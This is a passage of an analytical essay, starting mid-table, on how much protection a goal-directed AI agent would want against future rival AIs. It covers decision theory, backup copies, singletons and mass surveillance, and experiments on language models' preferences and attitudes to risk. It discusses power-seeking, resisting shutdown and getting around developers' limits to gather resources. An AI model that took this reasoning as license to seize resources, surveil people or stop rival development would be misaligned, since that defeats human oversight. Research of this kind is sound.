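| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 32 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 14 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
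| 1 in a billion | 21 | about 32,000 | 1 billion | 10^18 |

This cap may never affect an agent with worthwhile alternatives and a fixed possible loss. If each unit costs one millionth and α equals 1, the agent stops at a level of 1,000 even without the cap, and its risk there is still a thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold. The cap matters only if each unit costs less than 10^(−12).

The cap matters much more when losses grow with the rival's strength. With α equal to 1, losses of *x*^1.5 and the same cost of one millionth, the best level by the overtaking criterion was 10^12, which cost a million units of utility. A threshold of one in a million reduces the level to one million and the cost to 1, while a threshold of one in a billion gives a level of one billion and a cost of 1,000. The choice of threshold therefore largely determines the cost.

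There is no obvious way to choose the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that with a threshold of 0.00001, the rule still favours a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize over any sure good, and that gamble is hardly more sensible than one with a probability of 0.00001. The rule also behaves strangely near the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent would accept a 0.99-in-a-million chance of losing all million paperclips to avoid a 1.01-in-a-million chance of losing just one, because only the first risk falls in the discounted tail. They regard the rule as untenable when the outcomes are bad.

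Tail discounting also fails to stop an agent that has no other use for its resources. Once that agent passes the cap, its options differ only in the discounted risk, so it keeps building to reduce that risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has suggested, but not endorsed, a stricter rule that gives extreme outcomes no weight. Under that rule, the agent would be indifferent between stopping and continuing to build.

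### Small risks that add up

An agent that dismisses small risks one at a time can overlook a large combined risk. Suppose rivals could attack it in 10,000 independent ways, each with a one-in-two-million chance of success. If the agent ignores every individual risk below one in a million, it ignores all of these, although its total chance of defeat is about 0.5%.

Tail discounting avoids this mistake within a single decision because it treats every way of losing the paperclips as the same outcome, but it can still make the mistake over many decisions. An agent that accepts a one-in-two-million risk each year to save a little has a 39% chance of losing everything within a million years. To avoid this, the agent has to apply the threshold to its whole plan rather than to each year's choice.

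When the agent does look at its total risk, tail discounting may not restrain it. Tarsney (2023) observes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that we rarely choose between a sure thing and a tiny chance of something enormous. More often, we can slightly change a probability that is already substantial. For example, a voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Neither winning nor losing is in the tail, so tail discounting gives this small change its full weight.

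Likewise, if an agent has a 30% chance of losing its paperclips, a one-in-a-billion reduction in that risk counts for almost exactly as much under tail discounting as under ordinary expected utility. The cap applies only once the total risk falls below the threshold, which may never happen if some rivals would defeat the agent whatever it built. If the threshold is one in a million, a two-in-a-million chance of meeting such a rival is enough to keep the total risk above it. Every further reduction in the rest of the risk then has its full value, so the discounting rule places no limit on how much security the agent wants.

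Tarsney constructs a stricter rule, quantile discounting, that would restrain even an agent in danger. Under this rule, the agent ranks each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the two options percentile by percentile. If one option is better at all but a very small range of percentiles, the agent chooses it, however much better the other is within that range. The agent would refuse to accept any sure loss for a small enough reduction in risk, whether its risk was 0.01% or 50%.

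An agent that discounts the least likely rivals can have circular preferences. Imagine a million equally likely rivals, exactly one of which will come, and an agent with a separate defence against each. The agent is offered a small reward for dropping one defence. Accepting improves nearly every outcome and adds only a one-in-a-million chance of defeat, so it accepts. It accepts every later offer for the same reason. After a million trades, it has a million small rewards and is certain to lose its paperclips. If the paperclips are worth more than the rewards, it would rather be back where it started, with every defence in place.

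Tarsney proves that other rules besides quantile discounting produce such circles. They arise under any rule that always refuses to trade a sure improvement for a small enough shift in probability, as long as every outcome could be better and the agent prefers a better sure outcome to a worse one. But with a threshold of 10^(−15), every circle has at least 10^15 steps, which would make the agent hard to exploit in practice.

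Tarsney suggests that an agent could instead leave some options unranked and let its earlier choices limit its later ones. It would then refuse the last trade, because that trade would leave it worse off than when it started. But the policy would not require it to refuse any earlier trade, so in the example it could give up 999,999 of its defences and keep one. He concedes that taking the policy this far might be unreasonable, though he doesn't think it is clearly irrational.

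### Opposite risks

Another reply is that the agent can give small probabilities their full weight because the remote scenarios cancel out. One more layer of wall might save the paperclips from a powerful rival in one remote scenario, but in another it might provoke a powerful rival that would otherwise have left them alone. (Protection can also backfire in less remote ways, as we have seen.) If the two scenarios are equally likely, the agent can disregard both.

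Let *a* be the probability that one more unit of security saves the agent, and *b* the probability that it causes the agent's defeat. The unit is then worth *L*·(*a* − *b*). Yudkowsky denies that the corresponding probabilities cancel exactly in Pascal's mugging. Even if the stranger was as likely, before he spoke, to kill a googolplex of people as to save them, someone who meant to save them would be slightly more likely to promise to do so. With that many lives at stake, even a slight difference in probability would determine the choice.

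Approximate cancellation doesn't help when the stakes are vast. If *a* is 10^(−30) and *b* is smaller by one part in a thousand, a stake of 10^50 leaves a net value of 10^17. For the agent guarding a million paperclips, the same difference is worth 10^(−33), which almost any other interest outweighs. Cancellation changes that agent's decision only when *a* alone would justify what the agent gives up to build security and *a* − *b* does not. For example, if *L* is 1, *a* is three in a million and *b* is 2.5 in a million, a unit of security that requires giving up one millionth is no longer worth building. An agent that gives up nothing by building still builds whenever *a* is larger than *b*, however small the difference.

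An agent can trust that remote possibilities cancel out when it has no evidence that favours one direction over the other. Suppose it must bury its paperclips under one of two similar hills. Its choice might change history in a way that creates a dangerous rival or prevents one. Tarsney notes that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice might have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. For each way one hill could turn out worse, there is an equally plausible way the other could, so the agent may as well pick the one that is easier to dig.

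Building a wall is different, because walls are designed to stop some rivals. Whether a wall also provokes rivals depends on who sees it and how they interpret it. These two processes are unrelated, so the agent has no reason to expect their probabilities to be equal and would have to estimate each one. It could also make provocation less likely by choosing protection that others are unlikely to notice, such as a hidden spare copy of its software.

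### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers think we should not discount small probabilities at all. Wilkinson defends the view that Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, which he calls "fanaticism". In his example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria, or to one whose research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the life, but argues that we shouldn't rely on it.

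People are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. An agent guarding its paperclips would be making a mistake if it treated unlikely rivals the same way.

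Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One of his arguments uses a chain of gambles similar to the devil's tickets, and he admits that some readers will refuse one of the trades. Another starts from the principle that multiplying every prize by the same number should not change which of two gambles is better. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences in probability have absurdly large effects.

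A bounded utility function violates the principle. If *n* units of a good have a utility of *n*/(*n* + 1), a 90% chance of 2 units is better than 1 unit for certain, by 0.6 to 0.5. If both prizes are multiplied by 100, the certain prize is better, by 0.99 to 0.90. Tail discounting satisfies the principle but has the odd effects near its threshold.

Another objection, similar to the earlier one about remote galaxies, is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must hold that events in ancient Egypt can affect which gamble is better today. In many cases, they must also decline to adopt a ranking of two gambles that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

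These arguments are about moral value, which Wilkinson takes to grow without limit as the number of good lives grows. They don't require an agent with a bounded goal to behave recklessly. Fanaticism depends on a prize or loss large enough to make up for any probability, however small, and an agent that can lose at most 1 will never face one. But if it is right to be negatively reckless, an agent whose losses have no limit can't dismiss a rival merely because it is very unlikely to appear.

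## Does the demand keep growing if new rivals keep appearing?

So far the agent has mostly faced a single rival, then either lost its paperclips or kept them for good. But people may keep building new AI systems for as long as there are people, and an agent that wants its paperclips to last forever has to withstand every one. Suppose one new rival appears each year, with its strength drawn independently from the same distribution.

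### The strongest of many rivals

The agent survives *n* rivals only if its wall can withstand the strongest. Under a power law, one rival's strength is at most *x* with probability 1 − *x*^(−α), so all *n* strengths are at most *x* with probability

(1 − *x*^(−α))^*n* ≈ e^(−*nx*^(−α)).

This probability rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as *x* passes *n*^(1/α), so the strongest rival typically has a strength of about *n*^(1/α). With an exponential tail, the same reasoning gives a typical strength of about ln *n*.

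| Number of rivals | Exponential tail | Power law, α = 2 | Power law, α = 1 | Power law, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 14 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The two tails also differ in how uncertain these values are, as Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) explain in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*. With an exponential tail, the strongest rival's strength usually lies within a few units of ln *n*, however many rivals there are. With a power law, the uncertainty grows in proportion to *n*^(1/α). An agent that wants a 90% chance of surviving a thousand rivals therefore needs a security level of about 9 if it believes the tail is exponential, and about 9,500 if it believes the tail is a power law with α = 1.

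Preparing for the strongest rival seen so far is not enough under either belief. Suppose an agent watches ten rivals from a safe distance, builds a wall just high enough to stop the strongest of them, and then faces ninety more. The agent survives only if the strongest of all hundred was among the first ten, which has a 10% chance whatever the shape of the tail. The tail does affect how much higher the wall needs to be. For a 90% chance of survival, it typically needs to be about 4.5 units higher under the exponential belief, but about 85 times as high under the power-law belief if α is 1. Power-law records also tend to beat earlier ones by a wide margin. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the largest of many such values is roughly 2^(1/α) times the second largest, which is double if α is 1 and four times if α is 0.5.

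### When the yearly risks add up to a finite sum

Let *p*ₜ be the agent's risk of defeat in year *t*. Its chance of surviving *N* years is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_*N*) ≈ e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_*N*)),

where the approximation holds as long as each yearly risk is small. If the sum of the risks stays finite for ever, and no single year's risk is 100%, the agent has a positive chance of never losing. If the sum grows without limit, the agent is certain to lose eventually. This follows from a standard result in probability theory, the Borel–Cantelli lemma. It is not enough for the risk to fall every year, because it also has to fall fast enough.

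A constant limit on risk fails this test. The AI Futures Project has proposed letting each leading AI company incur at most a fixed existential risk per month, for example 1%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% in a year and 70% in ten years. The proposal covers a much shorter period, but the total could still reach 26% over 30 months, the longest that development can last in Gan's model.

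The next table compares three security plans for the paperclip agent. With α equal to 1, the agent holds security at 1,000, raises it as 1,000·*t*, or raises it as 1,000·*t*². With an exponential tail, security levels of ln 1,000, ln 1,000 + ln *t* and ln 1,000 + 2 ln *t*, respectively, give exactly the same risks.

| Risk in year *t* | Level in year 1,000, α = 1 | Level in year 1,000, exponential tail | Total risk, 1,000 years | Total risk, a million years | Total risk, for ever |
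|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 7 | 63% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 0.001/*t* | 1 million | 14 | 0.75% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 0.001/*t*² | 1 billion | 21 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

A level of 1,000 was the best choice against a single rival, but it gives the agent only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Raising the level in proportion to time still fails eventually, though the total risk takes about 10^301 years to reach 50%. Slightly faster growth avoids this. At 1,000·*t*^1.1, for example, the total risk over all time is about 1.1%.

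Demand for security therefore grows without end under both beliefs, but at very different rates. Under the third plan, between years 1,000 and 2,000, the agent with the exponential belief adds 1.4 units, while the agent with the power-law belief adds three billion.

These figures assume that rivals arrive at a steady rate and do not improve. If ten appeared every year instead of one, the agent would need ten times as much security with α equal to 1, but only 2.3 more units with an exponential tail. But if the typical rival doubled in strength each year, the agent would have to double its security each year to keep its risk constant with either tail.

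### Copies and the speed of light

Keeping spare copies can take far fewer resources than building a wall. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider something that exists in several places, where each copy has the same independent chance of destruction in each period and the owner quickly replaces lost copies. If the number of copies is fixed, they will eventually all be destroyed in the same period. But the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time for there to be a positive chance that at least one copy always survives.

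Suppose each copy independently has a 10% chance of destruction every year. Then with 3 + 2·log₁₀ *t* copies, the yearly risk of losing them all is 0.001/*t*², the same as under the agent's third plan. In year 1,000 the agent would need nine copies, whereas the agent with α equal to 1 needed a billion units of wall. Even if half the copies always shared the same fate, the agent would need only about twice as many.

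This protects against accidents, which strike one place at a time. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from events that affect every copy in the same way, and they note that adding copies stops helping once such events dominate. A very strong rival could pose this kind of danger, since if it could find and overpower one hidden store, it might find and overpower them all.

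Physics also limits how long protection can keep growing. Nothing travels faster than light, so the material an agent can reach grows at most as *t*³, and the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually stops that growth. If security is proportional to material, growth at the maximum rate gives a yearly risk of about *t*^(−3α). The sum of these risks is finite only if α is greater than 1/3. An agent facing a heavier tail than that would be certain to lose eventually, even if it used all the material it could ever reach for security. With a lighter tail, it would have a chance only while the growth continued.

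### Paying for protection every year

An agent with other uses for its resources might not choose a growing plan. Suppose each year of survival is worth 1, and protection must be renewed every year, using resources worth a millionth per unit. If *V* is the value of the agent's whole future, allowing for the risk of losing it, then for α = 1 the same stopping rule as before gives a best level of protection of √(*V*/*k*).

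If the agent discounts the future at 1% a year, *V* is about 98 and the best level is about 9,900. At 0.1% a year, the best level is about 30,600. Without discounting, the best level is 500,000, and protection uses up half of each year's value. In all three cases the agent picks a level and stays there, although it knows it will eventually lose. On average it lasts about 9,900 years with 1% discounting and 500,000 years with none.

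The agent wants ever more protection only if *k* keeps falling relative to the value of its future. If *V* is roughly constant and α equals 1, *k* must fall faster than 1/*t*² for the agent to have a positive chance of surviving forever. Steady economic growth might make *k* fall that fast, since a richer agent gives up less when it spends another unit, but growth may also raise the value of what the agent would otherwise have bought.

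In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study this problem for a whole society. In their model, technology improves at a constant rate and makes catastrophe more likely, and each year a planner decides what share of possible consumption to give up for safety. In their main example, doubling the level of technology while holding consumption fixed halves the yearly risk, much as doubling the wall does when α is 1.

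The society's chance of lasting for ever depends on η, the measure of risk aversion from the debate over the dismal theorem. If η is below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level. If η is exactly 1, it falls as 1/*t*, as in the agent's second plan. Catastrophe is certain in both cases. If η is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially and the society has a positive chance of surviving.

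When η is above 1, as in Jones's models, utility has a ceiling, so a richer society gains less and less from another 1% of consumption and the planner tolerates less and less risk. When η is below 1, the benefit of 1% more consumption grows together with the value of the future, and the planner has no reason to keep reducing the risk.

For illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set η to 1.5, technology growth and the discount rate both to 2%, and the present risk to about 0.1% a year. With these values, the risk rises for roughly 25 years before falling, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. By their formulas, the share of output that people consume eventually shrinks by 1.2% a year, so the share spent on safety approaches 100%. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year because the economy grows faster than the consumed share shrinks.

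This planner has a good chance of lasting for ever despite discounting the future, unlike the agent whose protection always costs the same. But this result depends on rapid growth. With the same numbers, if technology grew as *t*⁵ or more slowly, safety spending would increase too slowly and catastrophe would be certain. An economy that eventually depended on gathering new material at the speed of light might not grow fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the planner always chooses the best policy, and acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could overturn their conclusions about faster growth.

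### Deadlines, ceilings and experience

A fixed wall is enough for an agent with an end date. For α = 1, the best level grows with the square root of the number of years the agent has to guard its paperclips. If it pays for its wall only once, at a millionth per unit, the best level is about 1,000 for a single rival and about 31,600 for 1,000 years. With an exponential tail, the corresponding levels are about 14 and 21.

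Demand for security also stops growing if there is a limit to how strong rivals can be and the agent can reach it. If no rival can be stronger than a billion, an agent following the 1,000·*t*² plan has a wall no rival can breach in year 1,000 and then only has to maintain it. If the limit is 10^17, the same plan takes ten million years. An agent whose resources run out before it reaches the limit faces a constant risk of defeat each year, so it is certain to be defeated eventually if rivals keep appearing.

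The need for growth depends above all on the assumption that rivals vary in strength. If they all share one unknown strength, a wall that stops the first will stop the rest. Perhaps more often, the agent will learn its risk gradually. Suppose its wall stays the same and it starts out considering every yearly risk of defeat from 0 to 100% equally likely. After surviving *n* years, it should estimate the next year's risk at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 50% at the start and about 1% after a century.

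By then the agent should expect roughly even odds of surviving another century. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) describes Lindy's law, the general pattern in which a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. A long record of survival can therefore reduce the demand for security even if the agent adds no new defenses. It doesn't quite eliminate that demand, because risks of 1/(*n* + 2) add up to infinity, so the agent still expects to lose one day.

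The agent expects this because it never considered that its wall might be perfectly safe. If it had started with a 10% belief that the yearly risk was exactly zero, a century of survival would raise that belief to about 92%. But surviving weak rivals is weak evidence that the wall will hold against stronger ones, so an agent that expects AI systems to keep improving cannot rely on its record this way.

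### Preventing rivals from being built

An agent might instead try to prevent new rivals from being built, which becomes more attractive as the tail gets heavier. A rival that would eventually have a strength of a billion starts as a plan or an unfinished program, and stopping it then need not take more effort than stopping a weaker one.

Complete prevention would make the agent a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A world government or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging within its territory.

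Taking control once would not be enough, because people can rediscover whatever the agent destroys. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers technologies that would let a small group cause enormous destruction. He regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what is censored. Persuading most people not to use such a technology may not help much either. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use it might reduce the risk by only 5–10%, since one person could be enough. Similarly, persuading most developers not to build rival AI systems may not help much if one developer is enough to build one.

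The more general solution Bostrom describes is continuous monitoring. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious activity, and officers would intervene where necessary. If this cost $140 per person per year, it would use less than 1% of the world's economic output. He deliberately left aside most objections to such a system but stressed that this did not mean they were weak.

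Even good surveillance leaves some risk. If an agent with a wall of 1,000 prevents 99% of rivals and α equals 1, its yearly risk falls to 1 in 100,000 and its risk over 1,000 years falls from 63% to about 1%. But if the surveillance keeps missing 1% of rivals and the wall stays the same, the yearly risks still add up to infinity. To have a chance of lasting forever, the agent has to keep improving either its surveillance or its wall.

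Surveillance may need to grow much more slowly than a wall. If each layer of monitoring independently catches nine out of ten rivals that the other layers miss, the agent needs only two more layers each time its age grows tenfold. The arithmetic is the same as for backup copies, and so is the weakness that the layers may not be independent, since a builder who learns to fool one may be able to fool them all. If they are independent, the agent can slowly expand surveillance to prevent rivals, instead of rapidly expanding its walls. That would take few of its resources, but it would have to watch people for as long as any of them could build a rival.

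Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a superintelligent singleton could enforce a few background conditions while remaining almost undetectable in daily life, and warned against assuming that it would tend to expand its powers. How much freedom people kept would then depend on how much the singleton had to forbid to prevent rivals.

Gan points out that a pause in development removes the danger of advancing to a stronger AI system but not the danger of operating the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of their paper, argue more generally that once any risky technology exists, standing still is not perfectly safe, and the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. An agent that froze all research to prevent rivals might also give up discoveries that would have made it safer.

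Finally, an agent can prevent only the rivals it can reach. It cannot stop distant aliens from developing their own AI systems, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives such aliens as one reason to keep building defences. If the agent settled other star systems to prepare for them, it would also have to keep its own outposts from becoming independent, because by Bostrom's definition a world government is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

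## Do actual AI systems resemble the agent in the argument?

The agent in the argument has a fixed goal that extends into the distant future. It maximizes expected utility, has beliefs about how strong unbuilt rivals might be, and is free to gather resources and use them for protection. A real AI system that lacked any of these features might still protect things, but the mathematics would not reliably predict how much. The best evidence comes from experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

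### Do language models have lasting goals?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's answers, and these functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

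Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed. This doesn't show that they resist such changes in practice, but an agent that protects its own goals already has one kind of demand for security.

To see how models value the future, Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o, which OpenAI superseded long ago, discounted the later sum roughly hyperbolically, giving it a weight of 1/(1 + κ*t*) after *t* years. Such a curve gives the far future much more weight than a constant discount rate does. If κ is 0.1, the weight after 1,000 years is about 1%, while a constant rate of 10% a year makes it less than 10^(−40). But the experiment covered only five years, and a choice about money over that period is weak evidence of whether a model would guard paperclips for a thousand years.

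In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because people's stated preferences often differ from what they do. When models picked which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), with a correlation of −0.67. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured an option because of its position, and it could easily have been due to chance. The preferences in this study also concerned the work itself, and a system can consistently avoid a task such as alphabetising long lists without having any aims for the distant future.

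Models' choices about their own future look less coherent. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play a game in which they picked one, two or three and scored that many points. Picking three also brought a consequence such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. Only 5 of the 48 pairings of a model with a consequence showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none. In some of those 26, the model may have been following instructions, since the prompt made scoring points the goal. But a model that makes the same choice however severe the threat is not weighing protection against points. The researchers also varied whether more rounds would follow, which should matter to a model that avoids deletion in order to keep scoring, but the choices did not fit that explanation.

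Other researchers doubt that such tests reveal a fixed utility function. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the persona they adopted or how the task was presented. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that these tests can help diagnose a particular trained system but are not evidence of a stable utility function. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than the preferences they stated.

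A lasting goal could also come from a user. Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that language models are not very agentic on their own, but people can build them into systems that plan and act towards an objective. A company might tell such a system to protect its records indefinitely. The system would then have to judge how much the company would pay for more protection, and models make such judgements inconsistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues compared models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026).

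### Do they choose by expected utility?

Mazeika and colleagues found that as models get larger, the value they place on a gamble gets closer to its expected utility. This held even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, whereas a strict maximiser would always choose it.

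Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In one test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model, which chooses by average payoff alone, switches to the sure payment when it reaches about 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, while GPT-5.6 was as close to neutral as the test could measure. Most older models could also calculate the average payoff, but details of the story more often overrode that calculation.

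This neutrality has limits. When the gambles were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at an average payoff of $10 but would give up about 8% of the average for a guaranteed payoff at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% at $10 and 15% at $10 million. Claude was most cautious when the gambles involved its own autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. In one scenario, it chose a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. It said that human oversight catches its errors, though such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

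That answer could reflect a dislike of risk or a low value placed on extra autonomy, and the researchers did not try to separate the two. The difference matters for security because an agent that gains little from extra computing power but can't bear to lose what it has might put a lot of its resources into protection, while one that places little value on computing power at all would put in almost none.

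The tests that come closest to protecting something are scenarios in which a low result triggers a stated disaster, such as regulators seizing a bank. Some models chose the safe option however the researchers worded the question. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues suggest that these models treat the threshold as a line they must never cross. Such a rule is not expected-utility maximisation, and it can't be used to choose between options that all carry some chance of disaster, as every finite wall does when uncertainty about a rival's strength is heavy-tailed.

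A language model's attitude to risk can persist across different kinds of task. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and 100 people in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of the models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in drone navigation and the most cautious in the other two.

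### Beliefs about rivals and freedom to act

None of these experiments tested how strong models think future AI systems might be, or whether models would give up resources for protection against those systems. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* used only gambles with even odds, and says that rare, extreme outcomes still need study. Some models may also lack a stable estimate of danger. When Sun and colleagues repeatedly showed Qwen3-Max the same drone flights, the standard deviation of its risk estimates was about half their average. In the fixed-loss model, a similar error in the tail index could change the best level of security severalfold.

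Researchers could test the argument directly by having a model guard a stock worth 10,000 tokens against one future AI system, with a separate budget of 10,000 tokens for security. Each token spent would buy one unit of security, and the model would keep the rest even if it lost the stock. The researchers would vary the rival's distribution and the value of leftover tokens. An expected-utility agent would buy the following amounts.

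| Value of a leftover token | Exponential tail | Power law, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If a model bought 100 units under both tails, it would not be responding to the tail. If it stopped at 1,000 units when leftover tokens were worthless, it would have some stopping rule that is not in the argument. Repeating the test with floods in place of AI systems would show whether the model treats AI rivals differently from other threats.

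Newer models might just calculate the answer when the prompt contains all the numbers. In a second version, the model would read real forecasts of AI progress, give its own probabilities for several levels of rival strength, and decide how many tokens to spend on protection. The researchers could check whether its spending matched its stated beliefs, and whether rewording the prompt changed either. To give the choice real consequences, they could let the model use leftover tokens for work it had chosen.

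Even a model that passed this test would need resources to act on its demand for security. Developers and users decide which tools, accounts and computers a model may use, so it would have to persuade them or get around their limits to obtain more. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" with a command line and web access. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. But each session lasted at most ten turns and gave the models nothing to protect, so the results are weak evidence about what they would do with more freedom and something to protect.

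Mazeika and colleagues found that AI models stated a moderate preference for outcomes that gave AI systems power without coercion. Most larger models opposed coercive power. If these preferences guided their actions, most larger models would be more likely to build defences than to stop rival developers by force.

### Do agents seek power by default?

Future agents might seek protection even if present models do not. Tarsney examines the claim that power is useful for most goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. He represents ignorance of the agent's goal with a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance.

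If one option keeps open every lottery that another does, plus some others, a randomly chosen agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands the range of available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left.

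Most real choices trade one kind of power for another, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can settle them all. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes can either rule out any one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make any one three times as likely as each of the others. Ruling one out is better if nine outcomes are perfect and one is terrible, but making one more likely is better if only one outcome is any good.

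Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly perfect, and says such an agent especially wants power to protect itself against the few worst cases. The paperclip agent fits this description once its paperclips exist, at least if they survive in most possible futures. An agent with a bounded goal may therefore seek security in particular, but the theorem does not establish how much it would give up for it.

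Tarsney expects his results to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it meant sacrificing too much. An agent with a 99.9% chance of keeping its paperclips already has very good prospects, so near-absolute power wouldn't tempt it much. If many agents have comparable power, he thinks the usefulness of power may not help us much in predicting what they will do.

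In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that an agent that finds power useful won't necessarily seek enough of it to disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI system might keep spare copies of its work without being willing to seize a country to guard them.

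Thorstad criticises a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that treats the universe as divided into regions. The agent strips a region of resources if it can gain more by using them elsewhere than it could possibly lose in that region. Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, and the theorem gives no reason to think they won't. Another theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that most reward functions favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that this is much weaker than seeking power over humanity. The theorem does support a modest demand for security, since avoiding shutdown is a form of protection.

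Thorstad also suggests simple remedies, including bounded utility and risk aversion. These give an agent less reason to take people's resources to produce more of something. They are less reliable against a demand for security, because a ceiling on utility can increase the share of resources that an agent spends on defence.

The two philosophers' conclusions are compatible. Tarsney defends only the claim that power is useful for most goals and does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out what designers will do. How much security an AI system would seek therefore depends heavily on how people design it.

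### Designs that might lower the demand

Designers could give a system goals that end with its task, so that later rivals don't matter to it. Suppose a rival arrives once a year on average and a task lasts an hour. The chance of meeting a rival during the task is about 1 in 8,800, and the best security level in the fixed-loss model falls from 1,000 to about 11. Making sure that the goal ends with the task is difficult. Redwood Research's post on satisfying AI preferences warns that short-sighted preferences might be unstable while a system is in use and develop into longer-term ones.

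Another proposal is to make AI systems risk-averse about resources. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, hope that a misaligned system with this attitude would make deals with people instead of rebelling. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to match it. On a test of risk aversion, these models did about as well as models trained directly on the test's format, and two of the four did better on unfamiliar kinds of question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also trained a model so that its risk aversion came close to levels they chose in advance.

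Dhoot and colleagues chose constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent's attitude to winning or losing ten units is the same whether it has 100 units or 1,000. For illustration, let the utility of *w* units be 1 − e^(−0.1*w*). A deal that guarantees 30 units has a utility of 0.95. An agent that would lose everything in a failed rebellion will take the deal unless its chance of success is above 95%, however much it could win. A risk-neutral agent would give up the 30 units for a 1% chance of a million.

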